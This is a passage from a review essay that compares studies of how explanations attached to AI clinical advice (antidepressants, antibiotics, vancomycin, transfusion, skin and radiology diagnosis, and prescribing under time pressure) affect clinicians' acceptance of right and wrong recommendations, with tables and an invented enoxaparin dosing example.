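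Stan and colleagues recommend giving clinicians the same AI advice with or without explanations, then comparing the errors they catch and the time they need. Nagendran and colleagues propose a version of this for their simulated ward. Doctors would see safe or unsafe doses with a good explanation, a poor one or none, which makes six combinations. If good explanations work as their supporters hope, doctors who see them should stop more of the unsafe doses than doctors who see none, without stopping more of the safe ones.

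## Antidepressants, antibiotics and transfusion: acceptance compared with good decisions

Nagendran and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair safe and unsafe advice with different explanations. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) had already run a similar one outside intensive care, described in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They gave clinicians right and wrong advice about antidepressants, with several kinds of explanation. A later experiment on antibiotics recorded how often clinicians opened an explanation when they had to click for it, and another on blood transfusion compared a chart with an explanation in clinical language.

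None of the three is a pure dosing task. The clinicians chose which antidepressant to prescribe, decided whether a patient could move from an intravenous antibiotic to an oral one, or made transfusion decisions before surgery. A clinician can't settle partway between two antidepressants, as they can between two doses.

### Right and wrong antidepressants

Doctors often find an antidepressant by trial and error, and a third of patients still have symptoms after trying up to four. Jacobs and colleagues recruited 220 US clinicians online, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician read 17 short descriptions of invented patients and chose a drug for each. Five came without advice. The other 12 each came with a recommendation that the researchers had made up but presented as coming from a machine-learning model. Eight of these were right and four were wrong.

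Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a poor one (0). A right recommendation was a drug that most specialists scored as a best choice, and a wrong one was a drug that most scored as poor. For example, the wrong recommendation for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure was venlafaxine, which guidelines advise against in such patients. The screen showed the recommended drug above a list of alternatives that the specialists considered reasonable.

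Some recommendations had no explanation. Some had a placebo explanation, a sentence stating only that the recommendation was based on patients' diagnosis codes. Others listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The rest gave prescribing rules that two experts had compiled, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

The table gives the clinicians' average accuracy, which is the specialists' score for the drugs they chose. Without any advice, it was 0.357.

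| Explanation shown with the advice | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All four together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

If clinicians had ignored the advice, every figure would be close to 0.357, their unaided accuracy. An explanation that helped them judge the advice would raise accuracy when the advice was right (first column) and keep it from falling when the advice was wrong (second column). None of the four explanations clearly did this. The differences between explanations were small enough to be chance when the advice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was below the unaided level whatever the explanation, and lowest with the feature list.

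Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make overreliance worse. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they compared wrong advice plus a feature list with no advice, so the difference includes the harm done by the wrong advice itself. It is fairer to compare wrong advice with and without the feature list, where accuracy was 0.262 with the list and 0.298 without any explanation. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the effect of the list between a loss of 0.10 and a gain of 0.03. When the advice was wrong, clinicians were most accurate with the prescribing rules, but that could also be chance. The safer conclusion is that none of the explanations brought clinicians back to the accuracy they had without the AI.

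The experiment also found no overall benefit from the AI. Clinicians' accuracy averaged 0.356 with advice and 0.357 without it, although accepting every recommendation would have given 0.667. But the lack of benefit depends on the researchers' choice to make a third of the recommendations wrong. Correct advice raised accuracy by 0.027 (not statistically significant) and wrong advice lowered it by 0.058, so with two correct recommendations for every wrong one, the effects nearly cancelled out. If 90% of the recommendations had been correct and clinicians had responded in the same way, their average accuracy would have been about 0.376.

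That would still have been a small gain, because the clinicians rejected most of the good advice. The paper focuses mostly on overreliance, but underreliance reduced these clinicians' accuracy more. Some of the rejections may be reasonable disagreement, since the specialists all came from the north-eastern United States and prescribers elsewhere may have other habits.

### Why the explanations did not protect clinicians

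If the software recommends venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease and the feature list includes that condition, a clinician could take this as a warning or as a sign that the model had already accounted for it. The list doesn't show whether the heart disease counted for or against venlafaxine, or whether it should have. A prescribing rule at least connects a condition to a kind of drug, so it can contradict the software's recommendation.

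Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the feature list was persuasive because it was simple. They cite psychological research in which people found explanations with fewer causes more probable. They acknowledge that their own explanations differed only in how much information they gave, not in the number of causes.

The screen also showed the model's reassuring estimate of how likely the patient was to stay on the recommended drug for at least three months. The researchers set this between 70% and 80% for both right and wrong recommendations. They also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so that clinicians would not form a view of one model's accuracy. This kept the cases comparable, but it removed a protection that clinicians would have in a hospital, where they can learn over months which advice tends to be bad.

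The clinicians rated wrong recommendations slightly less helpful than right ones, at 3.40 compared with 3.52 out of 5. Their confidence in their own choices stayed almost the same, at 3.67 without advice, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. A clinician who made a worse choice after wrong advice therefore had little sense that anything had gone wrong and little reason to ask a colleague.

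Some of the answers are odd enough to call for caution. The 45 clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar with it. Choosing at random from the 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. Clinicians who reported more familiarity also tended to be less accurate, more confident and more likely to call the advice helpful. Jacobs and colleagues take this pattern as a reason to tailor AI tools to clinicians' experience, but careless answering could also produce it. They recruited participants through social media over two days and offered a $20 gift card for taking part. Careless answers would also hide real differences between the explanations.

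### Antibiotics: explanations that need a click

Jacobs and colleagues put the explanation on the screen with the advice. Software designers often hide it behind a link instead to avoid cluttering the page. Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, tested a system with the explanation behind a link with 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals. Each clinician read 12 written cases of patients on intravenous antibiotics and decided whether each patient could switch to an oral antibiotic.

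In every case, the clinicians had the patient's data and a national decision aid. In some, they also had a recommendation from an AI model and another from software that followed the guidelines. Pages explaining each recommendation were one click away.

The clinicians opened an AI explanation only 9% of the times one was available. According to *AI Support Shifts Antibiotic Switching Decisions*, a trade-press summary of the study, just over half of them opened at least one. Together, these figures suggest that hardly anyone opened a second. If the software's advice was available for half of the 504 decisions, explanations were opened about 23 times, by at least 22 people. Most of those who tried an explanation evidently didn't find it useful enough to open another.

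Reading an explanation took roughly a quarter of the time spent on the case, which would be about 37 seconds of the average 148.5. In its own account, *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, the research network CAMO-Net infers that clinicians at the point of care put speed, clarity and trust ahead of technical detail. These clinicians were at a computer with no patient waiting, and they would probably open even fewer explanations on a busy ward.

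An explanation can do little good if few clinicians open it. In the invented example from the first section, explanation B cut acceptance of unsafe doses from 40% to 10%. If clinicians opened it at random 9% of the time, acceptance would fall only to 37.3%. The result would be better if they opened it mainly when the advice seemed wrong, and many of Bolton and colleagues' participants described looking further when a recommendation disagreed with their own view. But a clinician who sees a plausible but harmful dose, and has no other dose in mind, has no reason to click. The warning therefore has to be on the main screen, perhaps as a one-line note that a blood test is out of date or that few past patients received such a dose, with the details behind the link.

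The clinicians seem to have coped with wrong advice mostly without explanations. The researchers deliberately made the AI's recommendation wrong in some cases, and Bolton and colleagues report that clinicians were able to identify and ignore it. The trade-press summary says they "often" kept to their own decision, which is too vague to compare with the 83% of unsafe doses that doctors stopped in the simulated ward. CAMO-Net goes too far in saying that the finding challenges concerns about overreliance and automation bias, because these clinicians had a national decision aid and a second piece of software on the screen, which gave them more to check the advice against than many prescribers would have.

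They also followed cautious advice more readily. Overall, the software made them less likely to switch patients to oral antibiotics. The change was clearest in a case where the AI and the guideline software both advised against switching. Most clinicians without the software chose to switch the patient, and most of those with it did not. Not switching matched what happened to the real patient in the records, but that makes it a good decision only if the original doctors were right.

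The preference for caution matters because hospitals want software like this mainly to encourage earlier switching, which CAMO-Net describes as beneficial but underused. In *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making*, the group's earlier models indicated from clinical measurements alone that almost all patients could be suitable for oral treatment by the fourth day. If clinicians accept advice to wait more readily than advice to switch, even a system that gives correct advice could lengthen intravenous treatment. Half the participants disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions, so hospitals would not learn about such an effect by asking clinicians.

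### What pharmacists wanted to know before changing a dose

The closest of these studies to everyday dosing was a set of interviews, not an experiment. In *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems*, Liu, Barreto and colleagues (2023) gave 13 Mayo Clinic pharmacists eight intensive care cases each. For each case, the pharmacist proposed a vancomycin dose and interval, then saw what the researchers' AI recommended.

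The pharmacist and the AI disagreed in 88 of the 104 case reviews, and the pharmacist kept their own dose in 69 of those. Before the cases, nine of the 13 pharmacists had agreed that such a tool could improve their dosing decisions. When they did change a dose, it was usually because the AI's dose was already close to theirs. One described splitting the difference, a weight of advice of about 0.5. The AI therefore had the most influence when following it made little difference to the patient. This limits the damage from a wildly wrong recommendation, but it also makes pharmacists unlikely to correct their own large mistakes.

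The pharmacists repeatedly mentioned that the AI gave no reasons. One would not change a dose without knowing which factors had led the AI to classify it as too high or too low. Another wanted to know whether the system had detected something they had missed. Some wanted to compare the drug's expected half-life and its highest and lowest blood levels for their own dose and the AI's.

This last request seems the most promising. The pharmacist could use predicted drug levels to see what each dose is likely to do. The laboratory can later measure the level after the patient receives a dose, so the pharmacist could learn over time whether the predictions are accurate. Doctors treating sepsis can't check a Q-value against a measurement in this way.

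The pharmacists also wanted a number for the risk. One might have changed a dose if the AI had given a 70% chance of overdosing. Another wanted 95%, and an explanation of what the figure was based on. That pharmacist probably didn't believe that the AI's 95% would mean 95%. Taken literally, a 95% threshold makes sense only if giving too little vancomycin is 19 times as harmful as giving too much. A probability is useful only if the system's past probabilities have matched what happened, and validation is needed to check this.

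Other objections concerned factors that might have been missing from the AI's model. One patient had an infected knee joint, and the pharmacist wanted a higher dose so that enough of the drug would reach it. Other pharmacists wanted the results of bacterial cultures, or trends in kidney function instead of a single reading. An accurate explanation might well have reduced acceptance in these cases. If it had shown that the model did not use the infection's location, the pharmacist would have had a good reason to keep the higher dose.

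Liu and colleagues treat the low acceptance as a problem and recommend improving compliance by making the system more transparent and building it into the electronic record. But they did not establish whose dose was better in the 69 cases, so the pharmacists may have been right to keep their own dose in most of them or in few. The pharmacists knew that the AI had performed very well overall, but they also knew their patients' usual course, and some planned to start high and measure the drug level early.

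Time was less of an obstacle here than in septic shock. Eight of the pharmacists said they took up to ten minutes to set a dose for a new patient, and the other five said 11 to 20. A 37-second explanation would fit easily into that time if it replaced some of their searching through records.

Other clinicians have asked more for proof that the system works than for reasons behind each recommendation. In *Qualitative study on physicians' acceptance of a clinical decision support system*, doctors who used software to manage anaemia in dialysis patients all said that robust clinical evidence was the most important influence on whether they would accept it. They estimated that they adopted 50% to 90% of its recommendations. If a recommendation looked reasonable, they might adopt it without going back to the patient's data, which saves time but can let a plausible wrong dose through. Better trial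 evidence would justify more trust in the software as a whole, but it might also make doctors check individual doses even less.

Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, found a related difference between clinicians and developers in Dutch interviews from 2024. The eight clinicians wanted to know how to use a result and what to do next, while the eight AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians using a dosing tool might ask when to measure the drug level again, or what change in the patient should make them reconsider the dose.

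### Transfusion: a chart or a clinical explanation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested whether an explanation closer to clinicians' own reasoning would make a difference. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about written cases, saw the software's advice and then decided again. The advice came alone, with a SHAP chart (bars showing how much each item of patient data contributed to the model's output), or with a clinical explanation. There were six cases for each format.

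Clinicians accepted the advice more when it came with the clinical explanation than when it came alone or with the SHAP chart. Those who gave higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and usability also tended to accept it more. In the London experiment, by contrast, doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not prescribe closer to the AI's doses. The results also differ from those of *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, a 2023 study in which adding an explanation did not significantly change health workers' satisfaction, trust or understanding. Differences in the wording and form of the explanations may account for some of this disagreement.

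Clinical language has an advantage over SHAP, which many clinicians have never come across. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, one participant did not know what a SHAP value was. After a short explanation, most participants found the chart intuitive, and many liked how quickly they could read it. Several wanted it to show normal ranges too. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review from the same year, found that hospital staff also liked simple bar charts but were confused by negative numbers and by figures that did not add up to 100%. SHAP contributions are often negative and rarely add up to 100%.

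So clinicians don't simply prefer words to charts, but in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), a preference for text seemed to account for much of the apparent difference between two methods of explanation. Members of the public and medical students saw explanations from either SHAP or Occlusion-1, which measures how a model's output changes when one input is missing. They reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1, but once format was taken into account, the only clear difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart. The transfusion result could have a similar cause. Clinicians may have accepted more of the advice because the clinical explanation was easier to read than the chart, and not because it gave them better grounds for doing so.

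An explanation can also gain acceptance by matching what a clinician expects. In the heart study, one clinician approved of the SHAP chart because it put a blood marker of heart strain at the top, which "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". But a dosing system's chart could put creatinine at the top, as a doctor would expect, even when the dose is twice what the patient's kidneys can clear.

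The same applies to transfusion. If the advice is good, greater acceptance might spare patients unnecessary transfusions or ensure that enough blood is ready. But a rise in overall acceptance, trust or satisfaction can't show that an explanation protects patients from bad advice. In *Assessing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows*, a study of software for ordering blood before chest surgery, one group of staff insisted that the physician should keep the final say and the responsibility. That safeguard does little to protect patients if the explanation makes the physician as ready to approve a bad order as a good one.

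In the antidepressant experiment, when the advice was wrong, clinicians who saw the feature list rated it more helpful (3.48 out of 5) than those who saw any other explanation or none (3.36 to 3.38). They were also slightly more confident in their choices. These differences in ratings may be due to chance, but a developer choosing a display by ratings alone would have picked the feature list, even though clinicians chose the worst drugs when they saw it.

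## Explanations written by language models

In the transfusion experiment, clinicians accepted advice more often when it came with an explanation in clinical language. A language model can write such an explanation for any patient in seconds. The text can combine the patient's history, a guideline and the arithmetic behind the dose, and the doctor can ask follow-up questions in ordinary words. But the model can write an equally fluent argument for a dose that would harm the patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured wording worsens automation bias, although none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly.

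### A sound argument from an old blood test

Take an invented patient, an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a blood clot in her lung. Her doctor wants to give enoxaparin, a drug that prevents clotting and leaves the body through the kidneys. A language model recommends 60 mg every 12 hours and adds this explanation:

> Her creatinine clearance is 50 mL/min, well above the threshold of 30 at which the dose must be reduced. The full treatment dose of 1 mg/kg every 12 hours is therefore appropriate, and a lower dose could leave the clot undertreated.

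The dosing rule is real, and the dose follows from it. But the model took her creatinine from the day of admission, when it was 0.85 mg/dL. This morning it was 1.7. A common formula for women is

clearance = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

The old value gives a clearance of 50, and the new one gives 25. The usual treatment dose for a clearance below 30 is 1 mg/kg once a day, so the model has recommended twice the right daily amount of a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

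A doctor could catch the error by comparing the stated clearance with this morning's laboratory result. The rise in creatinine is also a warning, because the formula assumes a stable level and her true clearance may be below 25. A drop in her urine output would be another sign of this. Looking up the dosing rule would not help, since the model applied it correctly to the wrong number. If the doctor asked whether the dose allowed for her kidneys, the model's answer might well be that her clearance was 50.

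The paragraph is still more useful than a feature list with creatinine at the top, because it contains a number that the doctor can check. If the model had written that her kidney function was "adequate for full dosing", the text would have read just as well, but the doctor would have had no number to check. A written explanation of a dose should therefore give each value it relies on and the date it was measured.

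### Skin photographs: who the text persuaded

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this kind of text persuades people. (*Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.) In the study, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Some participants saw only its diagnosis and confidence. Others saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the diagnosis, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short text by the language model GPT-4V.

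Without the AI, the participants were right 69.7% of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points once they had its help.

| Shown to lay people | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Like explanation A in the first section's invented example, the text led people to follow the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong. Compared with the diagnosis alone, neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was statistically significant by itself, but the wider gap between them was. On these figures, adding the text improves average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who measured only average accuracy would therefore nearly always add it, even where a wrong answer could be fatal.

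The quality of the text also made little difference to lay people. When the AI was right, even explanations that three dermatologists rated poorly raised lay people's accuracy more than heat maps or similar images did.

The 153 primary care physicians in the study had a harder task: they typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, which was itself right about 79% of the time. Seeing the AI's diagnosis alone raised the physicians' accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing the version with text raised it by 17.7 points, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about two points at most.

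Press accounts treated that last result as evidence of resistance. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that wrong advice did not mislead clinicians, while Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes their resilience as real but not absolute. The accuracy figures can't establish either claim, because physicians who start at 11.5% have little accuracy to lose. A physician who first typed "psoriasis" for a case of Lyme disease and then switched to the AI's wrong answer was wrong both times, so the switch left the accuracy figure unchanged. In dosing, a switch between wrong answers could matter a great deal, as when a doctor moves from a slightly high dose to a dangerous one.

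Xu and colleagues also looked for participants who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians given text, the share who fit this pattern was 19 percentage points higher for those who saw the AI's answer before forming their own. This difference amounts to only about four people, because the researchers divided 153 physicians among eight groups. Some of the physicians who fit the pattern may have been unable to diagnose the few cases that the AI got wrong.

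One finding in favour of explanations written by language models is that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with them than without any AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). This matters because doctors who know when to be unsure are more likely to ask a colleague.

### Radiology: steps, a list or a brief answer

A step-by-step explanation gives a doctor more to check than a bare answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), compared answer formats with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4 answers in one of three formats: a brief diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or one diagnosis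 with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control (points) | Wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 5.0 | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps help physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this very well, because radiologists who saw the steps followed wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw a brief answer.

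Part of the advantage came from GPT-4, which got one more case right when it worked step by step than when it answered briefly. With 20 cases, that one could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 percentage points between the two groups of radiologists. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage disappeared. Accuracy was 94.0% with the steps, 89.6% with the brief answer and 95.8% with the list. However, that analysis leaves out the cases in which the format could matter most, and the steps still came out ahead under a different statistical adjustment for GPT-4's errors. The experiment is good evidence that the format of an answer matters, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning made radiologists better at judging it.

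The list of diagnoses did surprisingly badly. In three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down, yet radiologists mostly stayed with the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five feels complete, so physicians stop considering other possibilities.

Another experiment, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, found less benefit from showing the reasoning. Physicians answered before seeing a model's diagnosis, after seeing it, and again after seeing the model's reasoning. When the model's answer was misleading, the reasoning did not reduce the harm. Physicians tended to rate the misleading answers badly, but that was not enough to undo the answers' effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with the confidence interval for one odds ratio running from 6 to nearly 5,900.

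### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

The explanations in the skin study could not have been faithful, because GPT-4V wrote them for diagnoses that another model had made. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis, and instructed it to give only the reasons for that diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V usually still described something that supported it. For one harmless mole that the first model had labelled melanoma, the explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues note that the explanations rarely contained invented signs and more often relied on ambiguous ones.

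A hospital could easily build a dosing tool this way, with a learned system like the AI Clinician choosing the dose and a language model writing the reasons. The explanation would then give medical arguments for a dose that the system had chosen by comparing Q-values. A developer could at least let the language model object to the dose, which the instructions in the skin study did not allow.

An explanation is more likely to be faithful when the same model writes the steps and then the answer. The model produces each word from the words before it, so the steps can influence the answer. But they may still misdescribe the basis for the answer. In one explanation from the radiology study, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma in a woman's eye and listed "Pathological Confirmation" among its reasons. Surgeons had removed the eye partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis, but the case description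 did not include the result.

Radiologists followed correct diagnoses just as readily when the step-by-step explanation contained errors (94.0%) as when it did not (90.8%). They had presumably recognised the diagnosis themselves, which suggests that they were not using the explanation to check it. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which explanations did not faithfully reflect the model's decision and so were of little help in verifying it.

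Some dosing errors are easier to catch. A doctor who redid the last step of the chatbot's calculation would have noticed that its meropenem dose for a ten-kilogram child did not follow from its own equations. A doctor who had the tacrolimus rule could have spotted where GPT-4 departed from it. The error rates of those older models are a poor guide to those of current models, but doctors can check a newer model's answers the same way.

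Faithfulness may matter less when a drug has an accepted dosing rule, because the doctor can check the explanation as a calculation. If the rule fits the patient, the values are current and each step follows, the dose is right by that rule, however the model produced it. No such calculation exists for noradrenaline in a patient with septic shock, so a doctor who confirms that every sentence of the explanation is true still cannot tell from it whether the dose is right.

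### Citations

A link to a guideline may help, because the doctor can read the source instead of trusting the model's explanation. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), using CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it writes an answer with linked sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, including some on treatment. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and answered again.

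Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Citations also helped indicate whether CORA was right. It was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting source, and 65.8% of the time when they did not.

Problems arose when CORA was wrong. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either CORA or the physician's first answer was right, but not both.

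| Physician's view of the sources | Gave up a wrong answer for CORA's right one | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| None supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

Physicians changed their answers far more often in both columns when there was a supporting source. The gap between the columns, which measures how well they told good advice from bad, was 12 points with a supporting source and 26 without one. These are small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. A wrong answer that a source seems to support may be more plausible than other wrong answers, and physicians might have accepted it without the link.

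When the physicians disagreed with CORA and a source supported it, switching was usually sensible, because CORA was right in 84% of these decisions. When no source supported it, CORA was still right in 67% of them, but physicians switched only a quarter of the time. They should have switched more if every error were equally bad, but their caution is easier to defend for a drug where a wrong dose can kill.

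In the enoxaparin example, a citation would make the problem worse. A doctor who opened the link would see that the dosing guideline supports the rule in the explanation, but would not find the mistake, which is in the patient's record.

### Physicians given deliberately wrong answers

Two randomized trials measured the effect of planting errors in a chatbot's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In 2025, they worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

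Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the errors did not affect the other cases, the loss on the cases with errors would have been about 28 points. Some of the gap is help that the second group did not get rather than harm from bad advice, and the trial had no group without ChatGPT to separate the two. The training did not make wrong advice harmless, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every physician received it.

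A larger trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning cues. Seventy-two trained physicians consulted ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score averaged ratings from three other language models. Physicians shown these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

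The traffic light gives no reason for or against the diagnosis, so it is not an explanation. But it varies from case to case and comes from outside the model that wrote the persuasive text. The trial tested both cues together, so the benchmark figure may also have contributed to the result. If the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light would make physicians even more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

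### From a diagnosis to a dose

The skin and radiology studies and the two trials with planted errors all concern diagnosis, so their percentages are not a reliable guide to dosing. A radiologist can compare the text with the scan, and a diagnosis is usually right or wrong, whereas a doctor can move part of the way towards a recommended dose. Pharmacists who set vancomycin doses every day also start with much more expertise in their task than physicians who can correctly identify one skin disease in nine.

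Readable reasons can increase agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones, especially among people who know less about the task, and this finding seems safer to apply to drug dosing. A junior doctor prescribing an unfamiliar drug at night may be more like the lay people in the skin study than like an experienced specialist.

The problem with lists probably carries over to language models too. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, physicians who saw two or three options chose one of them 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor options. One of the physicians wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". The advice came from a case-comparison model, not a language model, but a chatbot that offers three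 doses with a paragraph for each would give a doctor much the same choice.

An independent check is easier to build for many doses than for a diagnosis. For the woman with the clot, three more language models might all use the same outdated creatinine value and repeat the recommendation of 60 mg every 12 hours. A simple calculator connected to the laboratory system would use this morning's value, calculate a dose of 60 mg once a day, and show the doctor that the two doses differ.

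## An experiment on prescribing under time pressure

A doctor who sees a calculator and a language model disagree about an enoxaparin dose can usually take a few minutes to find out why, but in an emergency that check delays treatment. Swaroop and colleagues tested how time pressure changes what people accept from an AI, and whether it matters if they see its recommendation before or after choosing a medicine themselves. The participants were members of the public prescribing for imaginary aliens, so every case had a known best answer, which real prescribing rarely has.

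### Treating an alien

For each alien, participants saw a list of symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine. Some rules led to an intermediate symptom, which then counted towards a medicine. A medicine was acceptable if the alien met every condition in its rule. The best medicine was the acceptable one that used the most symptoms.

One alien was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and had a migraine and brain fog. Four of its eight rules decide the answer:

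- Seizures, shortness of breath, brain fog or confusion lead to low blood pressure.
- Migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together call for tranquillisers.
- Shortness of breath, seizures, brain fog or neck pain lead to broken bones.
- Broken bones or seizures, together with thirst and either vomiting or aching joints, call for vitamins.

The AI recommended tranquillisers and gave low blood pressure as the reason. A participant could check this in two steps, first confirming that the alien's brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and then that the alien has the other three symptoms in the tranquilliser rule. Tranquillisers therefore use four of the alien's five symptoms.

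If the AI had recommended vitamins because of broken bones, its explanation would have passed the same check, since brain fog leads to broken bones and the alien is thirsty and vomiting. But vitamins use only three symptoms, and the participant would have to work through the tranquilliser rule to find a better medicine. The explanation makes it easy to catch a medicine that breaks the rules, but not one that follows them and is worse than another. XPLAIN's reasons for lowering a digitalis dose had a similar limit.

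The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. An answer scored 1 if it was the best, 0.5 if inferior and 0 if wrong, so the AI's accuracy was 0.70. Accepting either an inferior or a wrong recommendation counted as overreliance.

Each participant worked in one of four conditions. In the no-AI condition, participants solved the puzzles without AI. In the AI-before condition, the recommendation and its explanation appeared together with the puzzle. In the AI-after condition, participants first chose a medicine on their own, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. In the mixed condition, each puzzle followed one of the other three formats, chosen at random.

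To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen. One counted down the whole session. The other counted down a suggested 60 seconds for each alien, turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, and then continued into negative numbers. In the AI-after condition, this second timer allowed another 20 seconds for reconsidering. The timers did not cut participants off if they overran.

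### Faster work and more bad advice accepted

The first experiment had 159 participants, who worked through four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers.

| Condition | Accuracy, no timers | Seconds per case | Overreliance | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per case | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 | 63 | – | 0.59 | 41 | – |
| AI-before | 0.74 | 48 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 39 | 0.56 |
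| AI-after | 0.75 | 65 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 56 | 0.42 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 61 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 44 | 0.65 |

Under time pressure, the AI-before and AI-after conditions had similar accuracy but differed in speed and overreliance. About 40 of every 100 recommendations were inferior or wrong, so a participant with an overreliance of 0.56 would accept about 22 of those 40.

| With timers | AI-before | AI-after |
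|---|---|---|
| Cases per hour | 92 | 64 |
| Minutes for 100 cases | 65 | 93 |
| Bad recommendations accepted per 100 cases | 22.4 | 16.8 |
| Bad recommendations accepted per hour | 20.7 | 10.8 |

Deciding first thus cost 28 minutes per 100 cases and avoided 5.6 bad recommendations, or about five minutes of work for each one avoided. That seems cheap if the bad recommendation is a dangerous dose. It is less clearly worthwhile if it is a slightly inferior one, and the overreliance rate counts both alike. (The difference in speed was statistically significant. The difference in overreliance between these two conditions was not, in this experiment.)

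For a patient in shock, the delay to their own treatment matters more than the total over 100 cases. A delay of 17 seconds would rarely do harm, but if real decisions slowed in the same proportion, a five-minute decision would take just over seven minutes.

The accuracy scores reflect little of the difference in overreliance. If half of the 5.6 extra bad recommendations were inferior and half were wrong, and participants would otherwise have chosen the best medicine, accepting them would lower accuracy by only about 0.04.

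Seeing the AI's recommendation first (AI-before) also saved almost no time. Under time pressure, participants took 39 seconds with AI-before and 41 with no AI. The AI mainly improved accuracy, which was 0.13 higher. AI-after took longer because participants made an unaided decision and then had to read the recommendation.

### Why a second experiment found more

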